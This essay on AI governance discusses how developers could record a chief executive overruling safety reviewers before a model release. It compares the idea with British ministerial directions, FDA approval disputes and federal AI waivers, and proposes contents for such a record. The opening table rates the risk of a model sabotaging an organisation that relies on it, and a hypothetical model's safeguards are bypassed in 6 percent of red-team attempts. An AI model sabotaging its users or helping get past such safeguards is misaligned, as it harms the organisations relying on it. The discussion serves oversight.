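| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
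| Automated research speeds up dangerously | Very low |
| A model helps someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| A model helps someone make a new type of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

For each danger, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models add and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Having both assessments helps anyone who wants to dispute the decision, because a company that reports only its own small contribution can hide a large shared danger.

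Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI "to date" passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because they kept the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. This argument supports Anthropic's existence more than the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already in wide use. A critic could accept the argument and still ask whether releasing the model a month later with better protections would have made Anthropic any less able to do those things.

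In the document, Anthropic devotes about 45 pages to sabotage, four to the benefits of being a leading AI company, and less than one to the overall judgement that weighs risks against benefits. That final weighing is the part a leader is personally responsible for, and it gets the least space, although much of the work behind it comes earlier.

The summary of findings gives one rating for each danger and attributes them all to "we", so a reader cannot tell whether everyone agreed on "very low" or a third of the experts wanted "moderate". Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the staff's criticisms along with each Risk Report. The directors may therefore know about disagreements that the public cannot see.

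Anthropic's April analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, whose timing a critic disputed, rated one risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company thereby acknowledged that it was going ahead even though the risk had increased, and later readers can compare this rating with the one in the next report. If three reports in a row give the same rating, someone should ask how much the risk has increased in total.

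### Why formal overrules might stay out of sight

No company in these cases published a document in which a named leader rejects a safety group's recommendation. The sycophancy update comes closest, but the advice in that case was a feeling that the model was slightly off.

Leaders may not overrule their reviewers very often. A chief executive who expects the SAG to object can fix the problem first or agree to a narrower launch. A compromise such as restricting Astra's most advanced cyber features to a few testers could turn a "no" into a "yes, with conditions". In that case the advice has worked, and the chief executive has no objection to overrule.

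A record with no rejected advice could also mean that reviewers are holding back. Those who expect to be overruled may soften their recommendations before submitting them, especially if the chief executive's team decides whether they stay in the group. Outsiders would see unanimous approval whether the reviewers agreed with the release or withheld their objections. Anthropic may have no formal advice to reject, since its policy creates no equivalent of the SAG.

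Companies also have good legal reasons to keep an overrule private. No American law requires them to make it public, and a memo that begins "the reviewers advise against this release" would greatly help a lawyer suing over the harm that followed. A cautious legal department might prefer that nobody write the disagreement down. That would make the company harder to sue, but it would also give the board less written information about the disagreement.

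An annual count of the releases the SAG opposed could help separate these explanations without revealing anything sensitive about a model. If the SAG had opposed four releases in a year and the chief executive had followed its advice each time, the absence of published overrules would be reassuring. If it had opposed none in a year when OpenAI released its first Critical model, the board should ask the group's members privately whether they had ever wanted to oppose a release.

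## Overrules put in writing in government and medicine

British government departments have published dozens of exchanges of letters in which a named official objects to a decision and a named politician orders the official to go ahead. Such documents are missing from the AI cases. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends money. If a minister wants to spend money in a way the accounting officer cannot defend, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction.

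### How a ministerial direction works

The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* gives accounting officers four grounds for objecting to a spending plan. The plan may lack legal or parliamentary authority (regularity) or fall short of the standards of public conduct (propriety). It may be poor value compared with the alternatives, including doing nothing. Or the department may be unable to carry it out properly and on time (feasibility).

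An accounting officer who sees a problem with a proposal first looks for a way to change it. If there is none and the minister still wants to proceed, the official must request a direction and specify which standard the proposal fails. Once the minister has signed the direction, the official carries it out "without further ado". The official promptly sends the request, the direction and any other relevant papers to the state auditor, the Treasury and two parliamentary committees, including the Public Accounts Committee. The department normally publishes both letters online. If publication would do harm, the auditor and the committees still get the papers, along with an estimate of when the need for secrecy will end.

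The person who objects starts this procedure, which is probably its cleverest feature. A minister can't avoid leaving a record by giving the order in conversation, because an accounting officer who then spends the money without a written direction must defend the spending to Parliament as his or her own judgement.

A direction transfers responsibility for a judgement, such as whether a scheme is worth its cost, but improper or unlawful spending remains so. The two Heron memos differed in a similar way, in that one chief executive disputed the reviewers' judgement, while the other accepted it and set the company's promise aside.

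### The Rwanda scheme

In April 2022 the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would take legal responsibility for them and decide their claims. The government hoped this would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats.

In *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel*, the department's permanent secretary objected to the scheme only on value for money (Rycroft, 2022). He accepted that it was regular, proper and feasible. But it would be good value only if it deterred people, and he did not believe anyone could obtain enough evidence to show that it would. He added that it might still work, and that it was "entirely appropriate" for Patel to make that judgement.

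Patel (2022) replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft*. She conceded that the government could not accurately model the deterrent effect from the start, but argued that waiting for such modelling would be imprudent because costs and deaths would keep rising if it did nothing. The department was already spending £4.7 million a day on hotels. She formally directed Rycroft to begin "with immediate effect", and the Home Office published both letters three days later.

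The letters show that the two had the same view of the evidence but disagreed about whether to act without more of it, which Patel was willing to do.

The British government eventually paid Rwanda £290 million, which is about 62 days of that hotel bill. A fall of about 8 percent in the bill over the roughly 26 months the policy lasted would have covered those payments. This leaves out the Home Office's own costs and the roughly £171,000 that, according to the National Audit Office (2024), it would have owed for each person relocated. Even with those costs, a modest deterrent effect might have been enough to justify her bet, but Rycroft's point was that nobody could show the policy would have one.

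The Home Office (2024) reported that the scheme ended in 2024 after sending four volunteers and no asylum seekers to Rwanda. Most of the £290 million was not recoverable. The department's often-quoted total of £715 million overstates what this one direction cost because it also includes the cost of implementing a separate law, the Illegal Migration Act.

The letters gave Parliament something specific to ask about. Later in 2022 Rycroft told MPs that circumstances had not changed enough to alter his judgement, as Civil Service World reported. In December 2023 the Public Accounts Committee asked him and his colleagues 105 questions at its hearing *UK-Rwanda Migration and Economic Development Partnership* (2023), which the head of the National Audit Office attended.

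The payments continued despite this. That same month, Rycroft told two committee chairs in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary Matthew Rycroft to Dame Diana Johnson* that the 2022 direction covered all the payments, including £50 million due in the next financial year. By then the Supreme Court had ruled the scheme unlawful and the government had negotiated a new treaty. Patel had left the job over a year earlier, and £150 million of the £290 million went to Rwanda after she left.

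HM Treasury now tells accounting officers that when circumstances change, they should consider whether an existing direction still gives enough cover and check that the minister still supports it. AI companies would need a similar rule, because the residual risk a chief executive accepts for a model in March may be quite different by September if customers have since connected the model to their bank accounts.

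### Few directions, and two ways to read that

Directions are rare. Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Treasury received notice of 26 between 1990 and July 2000, with no more than five in any year. The government's *Ministerial Directions* collection shows none between 2011 and 2014. The Institute for Government (2021) found 19 in 2020, when ministers were spending quickly in response to the pandemic, compared with an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade.

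The sums vary enormously. One direction covered a vast scheme to protect banks' assets in 2009, while another authorised £500 for flights to Croatia so that a father could attend the trial of those accused of murdering his son, a British serviceman. Few people would call the minister who authorised the flights reckless. Directions let a minister consider things, such as compassion, that the official's tests leave out.

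A low count of directions could mean that ministers usually listen, or that officials usually keep quiet. The Institute for Government suspected that officials were keeping quiet in an older commentary, written when there had been no directions since the 2010 election. It noted that permanent secretaries are reluctant to expose differences with their ministers. At the time, 31 of 191 major government projects had one of the two worst ratings for delivery, yet each project's accounting officer had implicitly endorsed it as feasible and good value. Some of those projects had probably looked sound at the start and gone wrong later, but it is hard to believe that none of the 31 gave an accounting officer reason to object.

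A high number of ministerial directions causes a different problem. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* reported the Institute's finding that each direction attracted less attention as the number rose in 2020. Parliament's scrutiny depends on directions being rare enough that somebody reads them.

The public counts are also incomplete. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, a Treasury minister replied that the government does not publish that information, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). Voters don't know the answer, though committee chairs should, because they receive the papers.

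### The drug that Janet Woodcock approved

Unlike Patel and Rycroft, who agreed about the evidence, a leader at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed with her reviewers in 2016 about what the evidence meant.

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys gradually lose the ability to walk because their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, relied heavily on a trial with 12 patients. The company wanted accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant if a drug changes a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The measure was the level of dystrophin. According to the drug's label, the average level in a later study rose from 0.16 percent of normal to 0.44 percent over 48 weeks.

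The FDA's outside advisers voted 7 to 6 in April 2016 that this sort of evidence was not good enough. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency's neurology reviewers, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists also thought Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose studied. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center and had the authority to decide, approved the drug anyway. According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, she rejected the idea that dystrophin had to reach at least 10 percent of normal and argued that the drug had clearly increased it in some patients. Dystrophin averaged 0.44 percent of normal, less than a twentieth of that threshold, so the decision depended on whether a very small amount might help.

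Ellis Unger, one of the officials she had overruled, led the office that supervised the review. He appealed under the FDA's written procedure for such disputes, setting out his objections in 27 pages (Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*). The appeal went to a review board chaired by the agency's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, who reported on it to the commissioner, Robert Califf, on August 8 (Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*).

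Unger objected to the procedure as well as the science. CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency* reports that he thought Woodcock had made up her mind before reviewing all the relevant evidence, and that he feared a precedent for approving rare-disease drugs on a center director's opinion alone. If he was right about the timing, part of the decision resembled a bypass, because a leader can hardly weigh advice she has not yet read.

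Members of the review board were also concerned that Woodcock had warned that Sarepta might run short of money without the approval, BioPharma Dive reported. That could matter to patients, because a bankrupt company cannot finish developing a drug. But a company's finances are not evidence of whether its drug works, and the legal test covers only the drug.

Califf let the decision stand. In his memo of September 16, he found that Woodcock had not departed from her responsibilities or given in to pressure from patients or the press. He deferred to her on the science, writing that he had no expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that the record contained adequate evidence for her conclusion. He also thought a political appointee should not change a decision made by career staff.

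This deference is understandable, but it made the appeal much weaker than it looked. Unger and his colleagues were career staff too, and they had examined the data most closely. Califf checked that Woodcock had behaved properly and that some evidence supported her, but he did not decide whether she or the reviewers had the better argument. Yet he was willing to judge other science in the same file, and called for a correction or retraction of a published 2013 study of the drug, according to BioSpace's *Saga Continues for Sarepta as FDA Head Calls for Retraction*.

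The FDA approved eteplirsen three days after Califf's memo and released the internal file, including Unger's appeal and Borio's report. It also required Sarepta to run a new trial to test whether the drug helped patients. In 2019, when the company sought approval for a similar drug using the same laboratory measure, Unger objected again. Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* recounted that Peter Stein, another senior official, approved that drug but pointed out that Sarepta had not carried out the eteplirsen trial on time. Woodcock had accepted uncertainty on the understanding that Sarepta would soon reduce it, but the company had less reason to hurry once the drug was on sale.

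It is hard to say how typical her decision was. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (*Milbank Quarterly*, 2019) found that the FDA disagreed with its outside committees about 22 percent of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that in roughly three-quarters of those cases the agency was more cautious than the committee. Daval and colleagues found a different pattern in votes on drug approvals from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved about a third of the drugs that received a negative vote, but turned down only about 3 percent of those that received a positive one. Zhang and colleagues also counted other kinds of decisions, such as safety actions, which may explain part of the difference. Neither study measured how often a director overrules the agency's own staff.

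### Elevidys, approved twice

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center responsible for it, approved it against his reviewers' advice in June 2023, at first only for four- and five-year-olds who could walk. He began his *Center Director Decisional Memo* by stating that he had read the reviews and recommendations of the offices involved, which he listed by name. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether whoever approved the launch of GPT-4o had read its safety reviews.

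The trial meant to confirm the benefit then failed. The reviewers concluded that Elevidys had not been shown to help patients, but Marks judged that the evidence as a whole supported full approval, according to Citeline's *Déjà Vu*. In June 2024 he granted it for patients aged four and over who could walk. He also gave accelerated approval for those who could not, and explained both decisions in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo*. In their clinical review, which the FDA published and Public Citizen quoted, the staff described him as approving the application by "overriding" them.

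In 2025 two boys who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys. That November the FDA added its most serious warning to the label and limited the therapy to patients who can walk, which removed the group Marks had added in 2024.

The reviewers objected mainly that the therapy had not been shown to work, so the deaths do not prove that they had foreseen this danger. Doctors accept serious risks from a treatment that clearly helps, but the weaker the evidence of benefit, the less risk a patient should have to take. A leader who overrules reviewers on benefit is therefore also making a decision about safety, even if nobody has raised a safety concern.

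Marks had the authority to write his memos, which were clear, public and signed. They did not protect those patients, but a later FDA director or a parent can use them to find out who extended the treatment to boys in wheelchairs, and on what grounds.

### Officials who can only say no

An American university official could not do what Woodcock and Marks did, even with a written memo. Before researchers experiment on people, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that includes at least one member from outside the institution, usually has to approve the study. Officials may then review the study and block it, but they cannot approve one that the board has not. The eCFR's *Review by institution* sets out this rule for research regulated by the FDA, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution* has almost identical wording for research under the health department's rules.

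The rule mainly protects the volunteers. They bear most of the physical risk of a study, while the university stands to gain grants, patents and prestige, so the rule prevents the university from overturning a refusal. It also makes the board harder to pressure, because the dean cannot take the decision away from it. Officials may still have good reasons to stop an approved study. They may know, for instance, that the hospital is short of nurses or that the lead researcher is under investigation.

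Suppose researchers propose 100 dangerous studies. The board refuses 90, and officials block half of the remaining 10, so five go ahead. If officials could also approve refused studies, and did so for one in five of the 90, another 18 would go ahead, for a total of 23. Even well-meaning officials could cause this if they were wrong or too optimistic fairly often.

The rule's drawback is that no official can approve a good study that the board has wrongly refused. Researchers can revise a proposal and resubmit it, but that takes time. The rule also has a gap. The regulation requires approval by "an IRB", so its wording would not stop a sponsor from taking a refused study to a more lenient board.

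Under a rule like this, Heron's chief executive could delay a model the reviewers had cleared but could not launch one they had refused. OpenAI could still have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic could still have paused its releases. As with any veto, executives might use the reviewers' approval to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. A university official keeps some responsibility because the official can still refuse what the reviewers approve. An AI company would have to make sure its chief executive used that power too.

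### Waivers for the government's own AI

The closest official parallel in subject matter is the policy on American federal agencies' own use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies in memorandum M-25-21 to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic barriers, but also to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses (AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025)). These are uses with significant consequences for people, such as deciding who receives a benefit.

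Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact systems, including testing before use, monitoring afterwards, human oversight, and a way for people to appeal decisions. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless it has a waiver.

The agency's chief AI officer grants the waiver. The agency must keep a central record of its waivers, report them to the budget office and release them publicly, the law firm Wiley explained in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. It must also publish a justification and its decisions about risk, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Publishing those decisions matters because an agency can avoid needing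 a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact, which would be an exemption by scope, like OpenAI's ruling on GPT-4.1.

Unlike an overrule, a waiver does not require the officer to reject anyone's advice. The officer acknowledges that a safeguard applies and excuses the agency from it. Managers in a hurry may prefer this to arguing with reviewers, and it leaves a more honest record than claiming that a half-finished test was adequate.

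Under the memorandum, agencies are expected to speed up their use of AI. The weak point is that the chief AI officer, whose job is to make that happen, also decides when to waive the safeguards. The budget office sees each waiver, but it also wrote the instruction to move faster. Requiring a second signature from someone with no stake in the project would be safer.

No waiver under M-25-21 has yet become a public test case like the Rwanda letters or the eteplirsen file, so the procedure's practical value is unproven. As with ministerial directions, a short list of waivers would be a good sign only if agencies were really testing and monitoring their systems. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum also had a waiver process, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so two administrations with quite different views on regulating AI both accepted that officials who skip a safeguard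 should say so in writing.

### What an AI company could copy, and what it lacks

A private developer could adopt the British procedure almost unchanged. The head of Heron's review team would write to the chief executive that the monitoring fell short of the company's standard and that the team needed a written instruction before it would help with the launch. The chief executive would have to answer that point or fix the monitoring. The letter and the chief executive's reply would go automatically to the board's safety committee. The procedure would take perhaps an hour of two people's time and needs no new law.

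The FDA's right of appeal would also be easy to copy, preferably with a final judge who is willing to decide the scientific question. The practice of publishing the reviewers' opinions after a decision would be easy to copy too, with dangerous technical details removed.

An AI company would find the recipients much harder to reproduce. Rycroft sent his papers to an auditor who does not work for the Home Secretary and to MPs who could summon him to explain them in public. Some of those MPs belonged to parties that wanted Patel to fail, which gave them a reason to read the papers carefully. An AI company's directors usually want the company to succeed and may have chosen the chief executive themselves. No legislature or regulator routinely receives the safety reviewers' objections.

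Leaders' incentives also differ. Woodcock and Marks may have felt pressure from desperate families, but they were not selling the drugs they approved. An AI company's chief executive decides whether to release the company's own product, which is closer to Sarepta's chief executive making the final decision on eteplirsen. The AI executive's reasons therefore deserve more suspicion than Woodcock's did, and they normally get less outside scrutiny.

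Ministers also have a democratic mandate that company leaders lack. When John Denham, then Communities Secretary, overruled his permanent secretary in 2010 over new local councils, he argued that democracy would be pointless if ministers could not decide that civil servants were wrong. Voters can remove a minister who makes a bad decision, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no vote on who runs the company.

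Finally, secrecy would be more common at AI developers than in the British government. British departments normally publish a direction, but they can keep it confidential when publishing it would do damage. A developer would often have a good reason to withhold part of an overrule, because criminals could learn how to attack from a memo explaining that the monitoring misses attacks spread over several conversations. In confidential cases, Britain sends the full papers to a few outsiders at once and publishes them when the danger has passed. A company could do the same for a weakness it expects to fix, but it would first have to find outsiders it does not control and agree to let them read the papers.

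## What the record of an overrule should contain

Ministers' letters and FDA memos have helped outsiders understand decisions after the fact. Having to write down reasons might also help an AI company's chief executive decide better, but only under fairly narrow conditions, according to psychologists' tests of versions of this idea since the 1970s.

### When having to explain improves thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people think when they expect to justify their judgements to someone else. According to Hall's (2015) summary, this expectation can weaken or strengthen biases. Philip Tetlock said in a Government Executive interview (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps if people know before deciding that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they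 don't know. They also need to feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

It matters whether the leader writes down the reasons before or after deciding. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) describes a study in which 325 people were asked about capital punishment and three other political issues. Some expected to defend their opinions in a taped conversation with another participant, while others believed their answers were anonymous. About half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and the rest did so afterwards. Coders then scored the complexity of those thoughts from 1 to 7. Simply calling capital punishment barbaric scored 1, and weighing terrible crimes against the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3.

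| Whom they expected to answer to | Average score, thoughts written before taking a position | Average score, thoughts written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who had already taken a position, those who expected to defend it thought in simpler terms than those who were anonymous, and mostly looked for reasons they were right. A chief executive who writes a memo after announcing the launch date is in much the same situation.

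The experiment measured complexity, not whether participants were right, and even the best group averaged only 2.05. Participants had no money or reputation at stake. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw that is closer to a boardroom. In it, people were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

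The best evidence about managers comes from *Do the Right Thing*, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about ad copy. Those who felt accountable sometimes favored information that the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes changing how analysts think from changing only what they say they think. A chief executive who knows what the directors want to hear could easily say it without thinking any differently.

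### Judging the reasoning or the result

A company can hold a leader accountable for how well they reasoned or for the outcome. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that laboratory studies mostly favour judging the reasoning. People judged this way are less likely to keep investing in a failing project, for example. But participants in these studies usually didn't know what the evaluator considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. Executives generally know what a good memo looks like and can produce one without thinking any harder.

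Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two approaches over ten months with 1,850 forecasters, who answered questions such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers judged one group on accuracy, another on the quality of its reasoning and a third on both equally. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from other forecasters' ratings of how useful the written reasons were.

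The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). The group judged on accuracy did best, at 0.277, followed by the group judged on both accuracy and reasoning, at 0.297, and the group judged on reasoning alone, at 0.330. The gap between best and worst is modest. On yes-or-no questions, it is roughly the difference between always assigning a 63 percent probability to the actual outcome and always assigning 59 percent.

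In a separate comparison, forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.411, and those judged on accuracy scored 0.282 (lower is better). The two groups were not well matched, so this large difference may not be due to accountability.

The forecasters judged on their reasoning wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. This may be the most useful result for an overrule, because a memo can help a director see what the decision depends on even if the chief executive learns little from writing it.

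Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments and found no overall difference between judging people on their results and judging them on their process. Judging results worked better for complex tasks and judging the process for simple ones. The exact effect sizes deserve little weight, because results varied widely and one of the nine experiments appears to be the forecasting tournament. The paper also lists the same pair of group sizes, 207 and 215, for two different experiments, and its listed groups add up to 1,362 people, although the text gives a total of 1,080.

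A company has to judge a leader's decision to release a dangerous model mainly on the reasoning, even though the decision's complexity might seem to favour judging the results. The forecasters saw how their questions turned out about three times a month, whereas a chief executive may decide on releases for years without causing a disaster or learning how close one came. The company can still ask the leader to predict things that happen often, such as how many accounts it will suspend for misuse, and check those predictions later.

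### Written reasons in courtrooms and clinics

A 2011 Kentucky law, House Bill 463, requires judges to give a reason when they depart from what a defendant's risk score recommends, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* The score predicts whether the defendant will miss court or reoffend. Defendants with low or moderate scores should be released before trial without paying cash bail, unless the judge decides otherwise.

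The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if the judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent. The median judge departed from the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalized judges who ignored them.

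These figures cannot isolate the effect of requiring a reason, because the recommendation itself changed at the same time. Judges may also have been right to depart from some scores. Still, if an official can overrule the default in two cases out of three while giving a reason each time, the requirement is not much of an obstacle. Judges' incentives favour caution, because they can expect public anger if someone they release commits a crime. A chief executive's incentives usually favour releasing the model, but a written reason is probably just as weak a check on them.

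The Intercept also reported that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Each explanation for an override might seem reasonable on its own, so a reader might notice the pattern only by comparing many cases.

The evidence from medicine is better because researchers could compare doctors who had to give reasons with doctors who did not. They randomly assigned 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles to different programmes for reducing unnecessary antibiotics. In one, the prescribing software displayed the guidelines and prompted doctors to justify in writing any antibiotics they ordered for an illness such as acute bronchitis. The prompt reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval about 3 to 9 points), according to *The effectiveness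 of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. An earlier pilot had found no significant effect, but it was too small to rule out a large one.

The improvement faded after the prompts stopped. Over the next year, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among doctors who had received the prompts and fell from 14.2 to 11.8 percent in the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The gap shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Doctors who instead received monthly emails comparing them with the best performers kept more of their improvement.

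The prompt may have worked mainly because typing an explanation was a nuisance that doctors could avoid by not prescribing the drug. A chief executive won't give up a valuable launch to avoid an hour of writing.

The researchers also planned to check whether the doctors' explanations were any good. Under the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, at least two trained physicians would independently classify each explanation, for example as following the guidelines, describing a legitimate exception, or neither. This is a much better test than counting how many doctors filled in the box, and a company could check its explanations for overrules the same way.

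### Eight things to put on file

AI companies have no obvious template for recording an overrule. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their survey of AI risk management to keep its scope manageable. The experiments and the disputed releases suggest eight items that the record should contain.

1. The reviewers' full advice, unedited. A summary by the leader's own staff can turn a precise finding into a vague concern. If the company has to remove dangerous technical details from some copies, it should mark every cut, as Anthropic undertakes to do in its public Risk Reports.

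2. The name of the person who decided, and the rule that gives them the authority. Without a name, nobody has accepted the risk. Citing the rule also exposes a manager who had no right to decide. If the leader is waiving a commitment and not just rejecting a judgement, the record should cite the rule that permits the waiver.

3. An answer to each objection. Leaders will otherwise answer the easy ones at length and skip the one that matters. If the reviewers number their objections, a missing answer is easy to spot. "I have no good answer to this and am going ahead anyway" counts as an answer, and often a useful one.

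4. The residual risk, with numbers where possible and the assumptions behind them. Two people can both agree that a risk is "low" when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 10,000. The leader should also predict something the company will be able to measure within weeks.

5. Conditions, an expiry date and triggers for withdrawal. These keep a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Britain's 2022 direction on Rwanda was still covering new payments twenty months later, under a different Home Secretary. A trigger has to be something the company actually measures, and someone has to check that the conditions still hold. Anthropic promises something similar for the safeguards in its Risk Reports, where it will either keep to what it described or track and report the deviations.

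6. Dissent, including disagreement among the reviewers. A group that splits four to one has told the leader more than a group recommendation can. The reviewers should also have a chance to reply to the leader's memo, because they will notice if it misdescribes their findings.

7. A timestamp from before the release, in a system the leader cannot edit. Otherwise a leader can write the reasons after seeing how the first week went. The 1989 experiment suggests an earlier deadline would be better still, before the company has announced a launch date.

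8. Proof that the record reached someone who can reverse the decision, and when. A perfect memo in the chief executive's own files gives nobody else a chance to act.

A company should record every overrule in the same format so that the records can be compared. Researchers saw Kentucky's racial disparity only when they compared many decisions, and a board might similarly find that its chief executive always rejects advice about cyberattacks but never about biology.

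### A 30-day release to 2,000 users

Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, tests another model, Plover, which finds flaws in software. Under the company's framework, a model can have a general release only if no more than 1 percent of attacks on its safeguards succeed, while the chief executive decides on limited releases. The reviewers think the 1 percent limit should apply to any release. They try 500 times to get forbidden help with a cyberattack and succeed 30 times, or 6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 4.2 to 8.4 percent, so bad luck doesn't explain why Plover missed the limit.

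The chief executive wants to give Plover to 2,000 vetted users for 30 days. Most of them protect the computers of hospitals and power companies.

The danger depends heavily on how many of these users are attackers and how many attempts each one gets. If each attempt independently has a 6 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.94^50). Even at the reviewers' limit of 1 percent, the chance would be about 40 percent. At the 6 percent rate, suspending an account after its third blocked attempt would lower the attacker's chance to about 17 percent. With that rule in place, the chance of at least one success would be about 31 percent if two of the 2,000 users were such attackers, and about 98 percent if twenty were.

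An adequate record might read like this:

> I am approving a 30-day release of Plover to 2,000 vetted users against the safety reviewers' advice. Section 4 of our framework gives the chief executive this decision. The reviewers' full report, which I have read, is attached. Their first objection is that attacks succeed 6 percent of the time. I accept this figure and do not expect it to improve within the month. Their second is that we have never tested our vetting against people using stolen accounts. This is true. We will require a physical security key, but I don't know how much it will help. Their third is that these users could wait five weeks for better safeguards. I disagree, because since January criminals have attacked twelve of the hospitals on the list through the kind of flaw that Plover finds. I expect about two attackers among the 2,000 users, which gives a 31 percent chance that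 someone gets forbidden help. The reviewers think there could be twenty, which would make it 98 percent. They also estimate that one in a hundred people who get such help could cause severe harm. The risk I am accepting is therefore about 1 in 300 on my estimate and 1 in 30 on theirs. We will suspend any account after three blocked attempts, and we will withdraw Plover from everyone within four hours if we confirm one successful attack or suspend six accounts. Access ends automatically after 30 days, and extending it will require new tests and a new decision. Four of the five reviewers oppose this release, and the fifth would allow it for 500 users. Their reply to this memo is attached.

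The chief executive signs on Monday at 9:10, the chair of the board's safety committee opens the file at 11:40, and the release is due on Thursday morning.

A director can now see that most of the disagreement is about whether the vetted group contains two attackers or twenty. She might propose starting with 200 users. Even if the reviewers are right about the share of attackers, that group would contain about two, and the risk would be about 1 in 300. Most of the hospitals would wait, but the company would learn something about how well its vetting works before letting in the rest.

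The trigger of six suspended accounts also makes sense. If the company should expect two attackers, the chance of six or more is less than 2 percent. If it should expect twenty, it would almost certainly reach the trigger, though possibly after one of them had succeeded.

The other record looks more professional:

> We tested Plover rigorously, and our safeguards blocked 94 percent of attacks. We consulted our safety experts throughout and took their feedback seriously. Leadership carefully weighed the benefits and risks and has approved a phased release to trusted partners. We will monitor the release closely and make changes if needed.

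Every sentence in the memo could be true. The 94 percent and the 6 percent are the same result, but the memo leaves out the reviewers' opposition and the 1 percent limit, so a reader can't tell that the safeguards didn't meet it. "Leadership" doesn't identify who decided, "phased" has no end date, and the company could "monitor closely" for a year without having to withdraw the model. If the only date on the memo is Thursday's, nobody can tell whether it was written before or after the launch. An auditor with a checklist might still pass it, since it mentions testing, reviewers, risk, approval and monitoring.

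### Objections to keeping such records

The longer memo would alarm a company lawyer. If someone used Plover to shut down a hospital, the victims' lawyer could show a jury that the chief executive knew about a 31 percent chance of forbidden help and accepted it. Reviewers might soften what they write if they imagine it being read in court. In the 1989 experiment, people who knew their listener's politics and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position shifted their stated views toward the listener's. On a 7-point scale where higher meant more liberal, they averaged 5.49 for a liberal listener and 4.37 for a conservative one.

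A disagreement can leave evidence even if the company avoids making a formal record. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring wrote emails, and the New York Times obtained them. A careful memo can help a company that behaved reasonably, because it shows what the company knew at the time and why it went ahead. Lawyers can give their own advice in a separate document. Some fear of liability is healthy for a chief executive when most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

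Reviewers may still soften their advice, because no company can promise them that it will stay private. Asking them for measurements first would help, since a count such as "30 of 500" is harder to soften than "serious concerns".

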